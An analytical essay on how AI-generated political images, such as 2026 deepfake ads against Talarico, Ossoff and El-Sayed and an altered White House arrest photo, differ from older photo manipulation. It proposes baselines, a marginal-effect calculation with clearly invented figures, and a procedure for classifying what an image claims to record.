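# Separating AI-specific deception from older image management in political communication

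## How politicians have managed their images, and what AI generation adds

Image management is the deliberate control, by any method, of how a politician or a politician's opponent looks in pictures. Around 1865 a printmaker put Abraham Lincoln's head on the body of John C. Calhoun, a pro-slavery politician, in an engraving that the Bronx Documentary Center describes as hand-drawn from photographs. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released an 85-second ad in which an AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for a Texas Senate seat, looks into the camera and reads out his old social media posts. Dale reported for CNN, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, that the AI figure also praises the posts ("oh, I love this one too"), though there is no evidence Talarico ever said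 those words.

People comparing manipulated images of politicians from 1865 and 2026 tend to say either that politicians have always done this or that it has never happened before. Both sound right because the first reaction is usually about the purpose and the second about what was made. In both years, a picture-maker wanted to show a politician in a way that no camera had caught. But nobody in 1865, or even in 2005, could have made a lifelike Talarico talk for more than a minute without Talarico himself or a very good double.

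The evidence for continuity is solid, but it predates current AI tools. Fineman's *Faking It* (2012), a history of manipulated photography, shows that photographers before the digital era already practised nearly every alteration that people now associate with Photoshop, including pictures of events that never took place. Paris and Donovan's *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019) similarly concludes that deepfakes are "no new threat to democracy". Fineman's history stops in 1990, with the first release of Photoshop, and Paris and Donovan wrote when convincing AI video still took expertise. Neither work covers tools that let a campaign volunteer generate a video of a candidate talking by typing a sentence. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, called the face and voice in the Talarico ad very good and doubted that most people would immediately know it was fake.

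### The older methods

The mildest method is to select what a photograph shows without altering its contents. A photographer chooses the angle, the moment and the crop, and a campaign chooses which of several hundred frames to release. Everything in the picture was really in front of the camera, though something just outside the frame might change how a viewer interprets it.

A campaign can also arrange what the camera records. A staged event is a real event arranged mainly to be photographed or filmed. For example, a candidate tours a factory and shakes workers' hands, but the tour would not have happened without the cameras. Scripted film goes further, because the campaign writes the lines, hires a crew and perhaps actors, and shoots as many takes as it needs. The candidate may be speaking somebody else's sentences, but takes some responsibility for them by speaking them.

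Other methods change the picture after it is taken. Retouching alters part of a real photograph. Much of it is cosmetic, and sitters used to expect it. The art historian Tanya Sheehan told DJangi (2024), in *These manipulated photos are the original political deepfakes*, that customers of early portrait studios wanted to see their "best selves". Soviet publications airbrushed Stalin's smallpox scars, and an official portrait of Mikhail Gorbachev omitted his birthmark. Retouching also had much darker uses. After Stalin's secret police chief Nikolai Yezhov fell from favour, retouchers removed him from a photograph in which he had stood near Stalin.

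A composite is a single picture assembled from several photographs. One well-known example is a portrait of Ulysses S. Grant on horseback in a Civil War camp. Its maker, working around 1902, took Grant's head from one photograph, the horse and body from a photograph of another officer, and the background from a third. The Lincoln print is similar, but its engraver drew the combination by hand. Good composites took a lot of labour. In PBS NewsHour's *What Did We Do Before Photoshop?* (2012), Fineman described the Canadian studio of William Notman, where dozens of technicians photographed each member of a large group separately, then pasted the figures onto painted backgrounds.

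Paris and Donovan coined the term cheap fake for misleading media made without AI, by cutting, slowing, miscaptioning or ordinary editing. The Media Manipulation Casebook's entry *Cheap fake* gives the example of a 2020 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, slowed down so that she seemed drunk. Cheap fakes overlap with the techniques above. In 2004, for example, somebody combined two photographs to put the presidential candidate John Kerry on a stage beside Jane Fonda, an actress whom many conservatives loathed for opposing the Vietnam War. The result was both a composite and a cheap fake. A composite that misleads nobody, such as a family portrait made for the family's own home, is not a cheap fake.

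### What generative models change in production

A generative model is software trained on very large numbers of existing pictures or recordings to produce new ones, typically from a written description. From here on, "AI-generated image" means a still or video that such a model produced wholly or in part, including an AI edit of a real photograph.

"Deepfake" is a narrower term for AI-made video, audio or images that show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Matthew Stamm, an engineer at Drexel University, told DJangi that the word first meant a video in which AI had swapped one person's face for another's, and that people now use it for many sorts of AI fakery. Limiting the term to depictions of real people is useful because a lot of AI imagery in campaigns shows nobody in particular. One example is a 2026 ad by a Maryland Democrat, which appears in Axios' *An explosion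 of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). It depicts no real person, only AI-generated men in suits labelled "Crypto" and "AIPAC" (a pro-Israel lobbying group) tossing golden basketballs into a carnival game.

The most obvious change in production is that nobody needs a camera. Every method in the previous section starts from something a lens recorded, even if a retoucher then heavily altered it. With AI generation, a person can type a short sentence, ask for a photographic look and "create a scene that never happened" (Barrie, 2025, *What the Photoshop Panic Should Have Taught Us About AI*).

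AI generation also reduces the need for source photographs. Whoever made the Grant composite had to find a picture of Grant's head at roughly the right angle and in roughly the right light, and then a body to fit it. A model generates the head, body and lighting together. It learned to do so from photographs, but for a good likeness of a lesser-known politician, the maker will usually have to supply some pictures, plus a recording if the figure is to speak. Such material is easy to find for anyone running for office.

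AI has also reduced the skill needed to fake a picture. Barrie, who teaches photography, suggests that public worry about Photoshop faded in the 2000s partly because people tried the software and found that faking a picture well was still hard. In 2023 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, noted that campaigns could already use cheap AI tools without knowing anything about coding or machine learning, and expected the tools to help campaigns with little money most. By 2026 this had happened. In Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), a Republican strategist says that local political groups are using the technology. That February, the Republican committee of a single Virginia county released three AI ads against the state's governor.

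AI generation also speeds up production. A skilled retoucher could spend days on a composite, while a model produces a still or a short clip in minutes. A finished ad takes longer because people still have to write it, choose among the model's outputs, edit it and get it approved. In *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*, a *Washington Post* article, Shuham (2026) says only that campaigns can now make lifelike ads "quickly and inexpensively", and a more precise claim about whole ads is probably unwarranted.

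AI generation departs most from earlier practice in voice and motion. Retouching and compositing were most successful with still images. To put new words in an opponent's mouth on film, an older campaign had to hire an impersonator or splice together things the opponent had really said. With cheap editing, the maker of the Pelosi video could distort her speech but could not make her say anything new. A congressman's campaign in Georgia has now used AI to put new words in Senator Jon Ossoff's mouth, in a video where his AI double says that he has only seen a farm on Instagram.

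The Casebook's entry describes a cheap fake as easier to produce than a deepfake, which takes advanced technology. That was true in 2020 but is doubtful now, when typing a description can be less work than editing a video by hand. The "cheap" in "cheap fake" is best read as a historical label. The difference between the two terms is whether the maker used AI.

### Recognised artifice and deception

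A picture can use artifice without deceiving anybody. Some artifice works even when viewers recognise it, and some works only because they do. Deception depends on viewers not recognising what they are looking at, so it fails once they are told.

Early trick photographers sold many pictures that viewers knew were faked. Pictures of men carrying their own severed heads were popular for decades, and a reviewer for The New York Review of Books says that such images "have no pretense of truth and cannot be considered fraudulent". The same review mentions an 1877 group portrait from Notman's studio, in which a railway's engineers seem to have paused together while surveying. Viewers often mistook composites of that sort for records of real gatherings. Photographers made both kinds of picture by much the same cutting and pasting, so the technique alone does not show which pictures deceive.

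How realistic a picture looks is not a reliable guide either. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* describes some cartoonish AI ads for a Los Angeles mayoral candidate as closer to memes than to deepfakes, and there the crude look does signal the joke. But another group's attack on Talarico, which Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*, examined for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, shows a lifelike Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. The rendering is realistic, yet presumably few viewers believe that the candidate recorded the song. (They may well come away with a false idea of his policies, which is a separate matter and one that a drawn cartoon could also bring about.)

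The March ad with the social media posts is harder to classify. A narrator calls it a "dramatic reading", and the words "AI GENERATED" stay on screen for almost all of it, so its sponsors can say that they hid nothing. They also told CNN that these were Talarico's real words. Farid answered that the label is so faint that he missed it on first viewing, and that seeing a candidate read the posts "lands differently" from seeing the posts. Both sides have a point, and the posts and the gushing asides should probably be judged separately. If the posts embarrass Talarico, they would do so however voters came across them. But the asides show him delighted with his own old remarks, which is evidence about him only to a viewer who thinks he said them.

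Two things complicate the test. First, whether people recognize a picture for what it is depends on the viewer as well as the picture, and that recognition can be lost over time. According to the Bronx Documentary Center, somebody in the 1980s mistook the Lincoln engraving for a photograph, and people have continued to reproduce it as one. Second, a picture can do harm even when viewers recognize it for what it is. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that viewers who know an ad is synthetic may still feel worse about the person in it. That may be a reason to object to the ad, but the objection is not about deception, and it also applies to an unkind caricature.

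### Scale and kind

The argument over whether AI matters in political image management is usually about whether it makes a difference in scale or in kind. A difference in scale means more, cheaper or faster use of a deception that already existed, while a difference in kind means an effect that no amount of the older methods would have produced.

Under this definition, a difference in kind depends on the effect. Synthetic video is a new technique, but it makes no difference in kind if it only leaves voters with the same false belief that a spliced tape would have given them. The words "no amount" also make the definition hard to meet. A county committee could never before have afforded a lifelike video of its governor saying outrageous things. But a rich campaign with a gifted impersonator could have managed something close, so the committee's new power counts as a difference in scale.

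Even if AI adds only scale, a very large increase in an old deception can do very large damage, which people who say "only scale" sometimes overlook. People who say AI deception is different in kind need to name an effect and explain why older fakes could not have caused it in any quantity. They most often point to doubt. Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, thinks the main harm will come less from fakes fooling people than from bad actors dismissing genuine recordings as deepfakes. Whether older methods could have had the same effect is disputed, since a politician could always call a photograph doctored.

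Paris and Donovan point out that social media spreads both cheap fakes and deepfakes at unprecedented speed, so some of what looks like an effect of AI may be an effect of social media.

### The order of the questions

A person judging an AI-generated political image has several questions to answer, and their order matters because a mistake on an early one affects the rest.

1. What would voters have seen if AI had not been available? An honest photograph is one possible answer, and a nasty ad made by older means is another. The choice can decide the whole verdict.
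2. What does the image invite viewers to believe that a camera or microphone captured, and how did its makers produce it?
3. How does it compare with the retouched and composite photographs of earlier politicians?
4. How does it compare with staged events and campaign films, in which the scene was real but somebody arranged it?
5. Do people believe AI fakes more readily than they believed older ones?
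6. Do AI images change opinions or votes more? A viewer can believe a fake and vote the same way regardless.
7. How much fabricated imagery does AI add to what campaigns would have put out anyway?
8. Given all that, is the difference one of scale or of kind?
9. Should rules target the use of AI, or the deception itself? Scott Babwah Brennen, a technology policy researcher, told Jackson (2026) of NPR that for fake, deceptive content it "shouldn't matter if it's AI-generated or Photoshop-generated or an actor". Most of the 28 American states that had legislated on the subject by March 2026 took a different line, and wrote rules about AI, mainly requiring campaigns to disclose it.

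## Choosing what to compare an AI-generated image with

People who say that AI has made political pictures more deceptive and people who say that nothing has changed are both comparing AI-generated images with a baseline, the situation without AI. They often leave this baseline unstated and then argue about the same picture without realizing that they are comparing it with different things.

A picture from January 2026 shows how much depends on the choice of comparison. Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, had helped lead a protest against immigration enforcement at a church in St. Paul, Minnesota. After her arrest, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph in which Armstrong's expression is neutral. About half an hour later, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*, the White House account posted what appears to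 be the same photograph, except that Armstrong is sobbing. Hany Farid thought someone had probably made the change with AI. A White House spokesman called the picture a meme.

### Three baselines

The untouched record is what a camera at the scene recorded, or would have recorded, before anyone altered it. Comparing a picture with this record tests whether the picture shows something that did not happen. Newsrooms have long held their staff to this standard. The Los Angeles Times fired a photographer over an altered picture in 2003, according to The Signal's *We've been here before*, and PetaPixel's *AI Empowers Fake Photos and Disinformation in Ways Photoshop Never Could* mentions photojournalists who lost careers over edits that look harmless today. The White House picture fails this test, and Noem's post makes the failure unusually easy to prove. Armstrong's lawyer complained that the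 picture shows her behaving in a way she didn't. But the picture would also fail if a retoucher had painted the tears on by hand, so the untouched record can establish that a picture is false without establishing that AI made any difference.

An image can be compared with what people who make such pictures for a living ordinarily do, to see whether its maker went further than colleagues would have. Editors, consultants and press officers tend to use this baseline, usually after someone has criticised them. Weatherbed, in *you’re here because you said AI image editing was just like Photoshop*, recalls that British GQ slimmed the actress Kate Winslet on a 2003 cover without her knowledge, and that its editor defended the change as "no more than any other cover star" had received.

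How we judge the White House picture depends on whether we compare it with memes or with official photographs. Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, quotes Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, who thought that people who live online would instantly recognise it as a meme. The administration had already posted plenty of cartoonish AI images, and compared with those it is fairly ordinary. But David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell, found its purpose "much more ambiguous" than that of the earlier images. As an official photograph of an arrest, it would be very hard to defend.

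Practice also changes over time. According to Stanford Law School's *When the Medium Becomes the Message and the Message Becomes Irrelevant*, "it's been Photoshopped" was an accusation in the 1990s but stopped being one because retouching became universal. The American parties currently have no shared practice on AI ads. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Republicans are "going all in" on them while Democrats shun them.

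The no-AI substitute is what the same sender would probably have published had AI not been available. Only this baseline isolates what AI changed, and mostly researchers use it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimated what the deceptive items would have cost to make without AI. In Armstrong's case, the White House could have reposted Noem's genuine photograph with the same caption, which called Armstrong "a far-left agitator", posted a crude cartoon, or asked a skilled retoucher to add the tears. If the substitute was the genuine photograph, the whole false impression is due to AI, but if it was a good retouch, almost none of it is. Half an hour is not long for a convincing retouch by hand, so the genuine photograph or the cartoon seems likelier to me, though a defender of the picture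 might favour the retouch.

The three baselines also give different results for an ad that Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, released in autumn 2026. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, describes a lifelike Talarico at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary. The words come from Talarico's real remarks, and an AI notice appears 20 seconds in. The scene is a fabrication compared with the untouched record, but unremarkable compared with Republican practice that year. Without AI, Paxton's campaign would probably have shown the same remarks as on-screen text, or as old footage if it had any, so AI added the scene and the voice but not the embarrassing content.

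### The effect specific to AI

With the substitute as the baseline, the effect specific to AI is a subtraction:

AI-specific effect = outcome with the AI image − outcome with the no-AI substitute

The idea comes from the study of AI risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much risk openly released AI models add to what society already faced from older technology or from closed models, and called this added risk "marginal risk". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same subtraction in a case about evaluating bids for public contracts. There, marginal risk is the risk when a person works with an AI system minus the risk when two people do the work. The paper treats risk as several separate quantities, including fairness, privacy and cost, so marginal risk is a list of differences.

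Political images need a list as well, because a single word like "impact" covers several things that can go in different directions. Four of them are measurable, at least in principle:

- **People reached.** Platforms count impressions, and broadcasters estimate audiences.
- **Share who believe the record claim.** The record claim is what an image invites viewers to believe a camera or microphone captured. A researcher can ask viewers whether the event took place.
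- **Change in opinion per viewer.** This is an average over everyone who saw the image, measured against a control group who did not.
- **Loss of trust in genuine images.** A researcher can show people real photographs and see how many they reject.

Belief in a fake image and opinion of its target are only loosely connected. The average change in opinion equals the share of believers times the average change among believers, plus the share of non-believers times the average change among non-believers. The second product need not be zero, because viewers who see through a fake may still think worse of its target.

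Loss of trust is the hardest effect to attribute to any one image. The Atlantic Council (2024) recounts how a claim spread in 2024 that Kamala Harris had faked photographs of a rally crowd, though thousands of people had been there. *We Now Require Expert Testimony to Believe a Photo* (ethicore) describes a genuine photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell in hospital that fact-checkers and forensic teams examined for days before anyone could confidently call it real. No single deepfake caused either episode, so an analyst has to estimate the loss of trust from many images together and then decide how much to attribute to each.

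In one large dataset, misleading AI posts were rated less believable than other misleading posts but were seen more often. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 posts on X that users had flagged as misleading through the site's crowdsourced fact-checks. A language model, whose ratings the researchers checked against human judgments, put 77% of the AI posts in the lowest category of believability, compared with 62% of the other posts. The AI posts drew 40% more impressions on average, and 12% more once the researchers controlled for topic, type of media, size of account and other factors. If the ratings closely match what viewers believed, the extra reach probably doesn't make up for the lower believability. The study also compares AI posts with other people's misleading posts on other subjects, which differ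 considerably from what the same person would have posted without AI.

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) compares generative AI with traditional sources of influence and argues that these overshadowed it in the 2024 elections. This indicates how large AI's effect was relative to the rest of a campaign, but not how much an AI image's effect differs from that of whatever would have been used instead. That difference could be tiny, or it could be the image's entire effect.

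### An example with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. A local campaign has $10,000 to make and distribute a fake video in which the opposing candidate promises to close a hospital. Without AI, the campaign would have hired an impersonator and an editor for $4,000. With AI, the video costs $400. The campaign spends the rest on distribution, at $20 per thousand viewers. Either video convinces a fifth of its viewers, and their opinion of the candidate falls by 5 points on a 100-point scale. The other viewers' opinion falls by half a point. The average fall is therefore 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 points per viewer.

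| Invented figures | AI video | No-AI substitute | AI-specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money left for distribution | $9,600 | $6,000 | $3,600 |
| People reached | 480,000 | 300,000 | 180,000 |
| Share who believe the record claim | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Viewers deceived | 96,000 | 60,000 | 36,000 |
| Average fall in opinion per viewer | 1.4 points | 1.4 points | 0 |
| Total fall (viewers × points) | 672,000 | 420,000 | 252,000 |

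An experiment that showed each video to a few hundred people would correctly find no difference between the videos. AI still accounts for 36,000 deceived people, all because it led more people to see the video. Across a district of a million voters, the extra fall in opinion is about a quarter of a point.

Now suppose that, without AI, the campaign would have spent $1,000 on an honest attack ad that reached 450,000 people and lowered their opinion by 1 point each. The number of people deceived because of AI rises to 96,000, since the honest ad would have deceived nobody. But the AI-specific effect on opinion falls from 252,000 to 222,000, because the honest ad would have been fairly effective. A fake can therefore deceive many more people than its substitute would have, while being only a little more persuasive.

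### Errors in the comparison

The most common error is to compare AI-generated images with an honest ideal that politics never met. According to Domus' *Should we really be afraid of deepfakes?* (2024), tourists in Washington could buy fake photographs of themselves beside President Taft in 1911. This worried officials enough to prompt a proposal to ban manipulating photographs without consent, but it never became law. Fineman's history has many more examples from before Photoshop, and Barrie doubts that any photograph exactly shows the truth. The unaltered record can still help show whether a picture is false, but the gap between a picture and the truth does not measure what AI added.

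However, PetaPixel points out that fakes were the exception for most of Photoshop's history. For many senders, then, an honest photograph is the most likely substitute for an AI-generated image. An analyst can reasonably conclude this in a particular case if the conclusion is based on evidence about the sender rather than nostalgia.

A second mistake is to compare AI only with older fakes that were caught. The Grant portrait and the Kerry and Fonda composite are famous because someone exposed them and others thought them worth remembering. Fakes that nobody noticed are missing from the histories, which makes older deception look rarer than it was. The same bias affects evidence about AI fakes. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan objected that their conclusions rested on known cases and might miss AI content that nobody recognises as AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their database may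 be missing many entries, and Drolsbach and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for posts that nobody flagged. A partial remedy is to start from a complete population instead of a list of scandals. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates risk without AI from base rates (how often an event happened in the past), case studies and expert advice. For campaign images, estimating a base rate would mean sampling from all the ads in an election before generative AI and counting the deceptive ones. This would still miss fakes good enough to fool the people counting.

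Others treat a long history as a justification. The GQ editor's remark about cover stars is good evidence that slimming people was customary in his trade, but it doesn't show that the custom was harmless. Weatherbed argues that it did lasting damage by promoting impossible standards of beauty. A practice isn't wrong just because it is new, either. In 2024, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to greet voters. Without the clone, he would presumably have stayed silent or written a note, so nearly the whole effect was specific to AI, yet it is hard to see who was worse off.

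The last error is to assume that anyone who could have made a similar fake without AI would have done so. For some senders that is fair. The fake Biden robocall of January 2024, which urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary, cost $1 and took 20 minutes to make, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The political consultant behind it was willing to pay for a fake and could have afforded a voice impersonator, so might well have hired one. But Weatherbed describes a colleague who used a phone to add a syringe and lines of powder to a photograph by typing a few words. Most people who might use a phone to smear someone this way could not have made the edit by hand, so their AI-generated image should be compared with no image at all.

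The alternative to an AI-generated image could also have been a genuine photograph. Donald Trump shared AI images of Taylor Swift fans in "Swifties for Trump" shirts in 2024, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, his campaign could have handed out free shirts at a rally and photographed people wearing them. In other cases, the alternative could have been an open caricature. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious to limit legal and reputational harm, and a drawn cartoon seems a better substitute for such images than a hidden forgery.

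The best evidence about the substitute is probably what the sender published before AI, together with the time and money available. Similar campaigns that avoid AI are also useful, though in 2026 they are disproportionately Democratic and may differ in other ways. If the evidence leaves several possibilities open, an analyst can weight them by probability. Suppose the invented campaign had a 50% chance of making the impersonator video without AI, a 30% chance of making the honest ad and a 20% chance of making nothing. The expected number of people deceived without AI is then 30,000, half of 60,000, and the AI-specific effect is 66,000. The weights are guesses, but stating them lets other people dispute them.

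### Whether to use precedent at all

Some critics would rather not consider precedent at all, because comparing a bad practice with earlier bad ones tends to normalize it. Each new ad can look acceptable as long as it is only slightly worse than the last. Ramesh Srinivasan of UCLA told Huamani that when the White House shares such images it "grants permission" to other people in power to share unlabelled synthetic content. Their posts then become precedents for later ones.

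Researchers have described the same process among AI companies. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers compare each new model with the AI models already available, every step can look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that standards can also collapse suddenly when one company's defection leads many others to follow. European transport regulation uses a precedent rule, which requires that a new system bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites that rule but notes that AI developers have no such shared baseline. Political campaigns don't have one either.

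A further problem applies only to the no-AI substitute. The more dishonest a sender's record, the more likely the substitute is to be another fake, and the smaller the AI-specific effect. This comparison therefore favors a campaign that has always lied over one that has just started.

Measuring how much deception AI adds does not excuse the deception. In the invented example, AI accounts for 36,000 of the 96,000 people deceived, but the campaign is responsible for all of them. The small AI-specific effect for the habitual liar is a correct finding about AI, but it does not excuse the liar. Kapoor and colleagues similarly say that their framework is not a complete basis for deciding whether to release a model. The no-AI substitute is also a more stable baseline than trade practice, because last year's AI ads cannot count as part of a world without AI.

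This reply seems logically right but somewhat optimistic about politics. A spokesman who hears that an image is "no worse than what came before" will repeat it as proof that the campaign did nothing wrong. Publishing the total next to the difference makes that harder. But the substitute will still become harder to estimate each year, because fewer campaigns will have a recent record of working without AI.

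## Working out what an image claims and how it was made

Before estimating what a sender would have published without AI, an analyst needs an accurate description of what the sender did publish. The sender and its critics rarely agree on that description. The White House called its picture of a weeping Nekima Levy Armstrong a meme, while her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, called it "outrageous defamation" in an Associated Press fact check carried by Sentinel Colorado (2026). Describing an image in a fixed order, starting with the easily checked facts, at least makes clear which part they dispute.

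### The procedure

1. List each step in the making of the image: what somebody arranged in front of a camera, selected, edited, or generated with a model.
2. State the record claim in one sentence.
3. Ask whether the event happened, and whether the person spoke the words.
4. Ask whether an ordinary viewer would take the image as a recording.
5. Note any label, with its wording, size and timing, and note who published the image.

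The first step produces a list because one image can go through all four processes. A campaign might arrange a rally, choose one frame from hundreds, crop it, and then use an AI model to add people at the back. Evidence for some entries will be thin, so an entry such as "probably edited with AI" is acceptable.

The record claim is what a camera or microphone supposedly captured. It usually fits the form "a camera filmed this person doing this, and a microphone picked up these words", though a long ad may need a separate sentence for each scene. The record claim is much narrower than the message. An opponent could call a senator vain in an ad, a leaflet or a cartoon. If the ad uses lifelike footage of the senator in a beauty salon, it also has the record claim that somebody filmed him there, which the cartoon does not.

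Whether the events are real and whether the words are real need separate answers, because a campaign can put real words into an invented scene or invented words over a real one. Often only some of the words are real, and the answer should then include a note of which ones.

The ordinary viewer in the fourth step sees the image once, on a phone or between television programmes, without having the original or knowing the sender's sense of humour. Both how lifelike the image looks and how likely the event seems matter. The answer is a prediction that an experiment could prove wrong.

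The label comes last because it has to correct an impression the picture has already made, and it may fail. *AI-Generated Advertising* (2026), guidance on commercial advertising from the law firm Loeb & Loeb, gives the example of an AI-made person who talks into a phone camera about a product. Viewers may still think a real customer is describing their experience, even with a disclaimer in fine print at the bottom of the screen. The firm knows of no directly relevant case, but it would not be surprised if the Federal Trade Commission, which polices such advertising, held that the disclaimer had not corrected the impression. Political ads fall under different rules, but people presumably read fine print no more carefully during an election.

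An image deceives people about the record if and only if its record claim is false and an ordinary viewer would accept that claim despite any label.

### Five images from 2026

The altered arrest photograph is the easiest case because anyone can compare it with the original. On 22 January, Noem posted the original at 10:21 a.m. Eastern time, and the White House posted its version at 10:54. Associated Press fact-checkers noticed that the badge on the person behind Levy Armstrong and the lights shining through a curtain are in the same place in both pictures, so the two cannot show separate moments of one arrest. In the original, Futurism observed, her mouth is closed and she wears bright pink lipstick. In the White House's version, her mouth is open, tears run down her cheeks and the lipstick is gone. Blavity noted that her skin is also darker. Noem's version had been edited too, to blur the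 agent's face, but any viewer can see that the blur hides a detail.

Which tool the White House used is less certain. For The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), reporters ran the picture through SynthID, Google's system for finding hidden markers that its AI tools leave in images. The first test indicated that Google's AI had altered the picture, but a later one indicated that it was authentic, and Google could not explain the discrepancy. Hany Farid thought an AI edit likely, so "edited, probably with AI" is a fair entry for the first step.

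None of the later steps depends on the tool. The record claim is that a camera caught Levy Armstrong sobbing as an agent led her away. She was arrested but did not sob. Kushner was there and saw nobody cry, and according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), photographs and video show her mostly impassive throughout. An ordinary viewer would have had little reason to doubt the picture, because it carried no watermark and, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*, the change was apparent only in comparison with the other version. Vice President JD Vance then reposted it.

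Ken Paxton's ad against James Talarico, titled "King James", is harder. A model generated Talarico, his voice and the desk at which he rewrites Genesis, while the campaign assembled the script from things he had said. The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) traces several of the lines to their sources. Talarico said that God is nonbinary, and later explained that he meant God transcends gender. The line about six genders comes from a 2021 legislative debate in which he discussed chromosome variations. He called himself "a Christian who hates Christianity", but added that he kept returning to the faith because he found Jesus' teachings more radical than any political philosophy. The campaign cut that explanation, changed some of his wording and joined the fragments into a speech he never gave.

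The ad has two record claims, that a camera filmed the scene and that a microphone recorded the speech. Few viewers would accept that a camera filmed a Senate candidate defacing a Bible. As Dale Leal points out, the figure starts with a pen and ends by drawing his own crowned face in crayon. It is much easier to believe that a microphone recorded Talarico saying these sentences, because the voice sounds like his and Republicans had already spread the nonbinary quotation widely. After 20 seconds, a notice at the bottom of the screen reads "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence." Because the notice covers only video, a viewer who reads it learns that the scene is artificial but could still think the script is a transcript of what Talarico said.

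In Michigan, the super PAC Front Line Action (an outside group that can raise and spend unlimited sums) attacked Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, in an ad. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes a fabricated family photograph in the ad that shows El-Sayed with Hasan Piker, a political streamer, and four women in niqabs, which cover the face. In another scene, El-Sayed, his half-sister and Piker play a board game whose cards include "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

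The two scenes need to be classified separately. The board game is presumably too blunt for many people to mistake for footage. The photograph is more plausible because campaigns do dig up old snapshots of their opponents. Its record claim, that somebody photographed El-Sayed in a family group with Piker and the four women, is false. The ad carries a written and a spoken notice that AI had created it "in whole or in part". Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026) explains that state law requires this disclosure, which is more than Paxton gave. But the notice doesn't specify which part AI made, so someone could reasonably conclude that AI made the board game and that the photograph is real.

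The ads about Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, have no AI notice. Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC aligned with Senate Republicans, ran a series in which a synthetic Ossoff gets beauty treatments, with lines such as "talks pretty" and "a lot to cover up". Ossoff called the ads "deeply troubling" and wanted them off the air. Disclosure reports show that his campaign paid a makeup artist only $2,887 this year, according to Torpy (2026), in *Ossoff makeup ads hint of Collins’ flagging foundation*. Somebody presumably did put makeup on Ossoff for that money, so the ads are accurate about the kind of thing he pays for, but they falsely present these scenes as filmed. They are easier to believe than the crayoned Bible because nothing in the scenes is absurd, and a viewer who has heard about the payments already half expects to see them.

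Torpy also describes a super PAC ad that makes the same attack with a human actor, who sits on a forklift and winces at Ossoff's makeup. The ad's factual claim is about how much Ossoff spends, which anyone can check against the disclosure reports. It does not present its images as a record of him.

The AI-made videos about Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, don't claim to record real events either. They put him and his opponents in scenes inspired by comic books, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), and the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* (2026) mentions videos of Pratt saving the city as Batman. They count as deepfakes, but hardly anyone would think a camera had filmed them. Fans made many of these videos, so a critic who wants to hold the campaign responsible for one should first check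 who made it.

| Image | Making | Record claim | Event and words | Taken as a recording? | Label and publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy Armstrong's arrest | Real photograph, face edited, probably with AI | A camera caught her sobbing during her arrest | Arrest real, sobbing false, no words | Yes | None; White House |
| Paxton's "King James" | Generated figure, voice and scene; script from reworded remarks | Talarico was filmed giving this speech while rewriting Genesis | Event false, words partly real | Scene unlikely, speech quite possibly | Notice after 20 seconds; Paxton campaign |
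| El-Sayed family photograph | Generated | Somebody photographed him in a family group with Piker and four veiled women | Event false, no words | Quite possibly | Written and spoken, without saying which part is AI; Front Line Action |
| Ossoff beauty treatments | Generated | A camera filmed him getting the treatments | Scenes false, payments for makeup real | Probably | None; Senate Leadership Fund |
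| Pratt comic-book videos | Generated | None | Openly fictional | No | Style makes the fiction plain; many by fans |

### Where classification goes wrong

Satire often loses its context when people clip it. Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the Texas House, published a fake YouTube video against her opponent with AI versions of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. According to The Texas Tribune, a narrator calls it a parody only at the very end, so trimming the last few seconds removes the disclosure. An ad against Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky, which showed him in a romance with two Democratic congresswomen, put its satire notice at the beginning instead. Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* describes parts of it as realistic footage of Massie walking, dining and laughing with them. A shot of the three at dinner, cut from the middle, would be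 entirely believable as a record of a real event.

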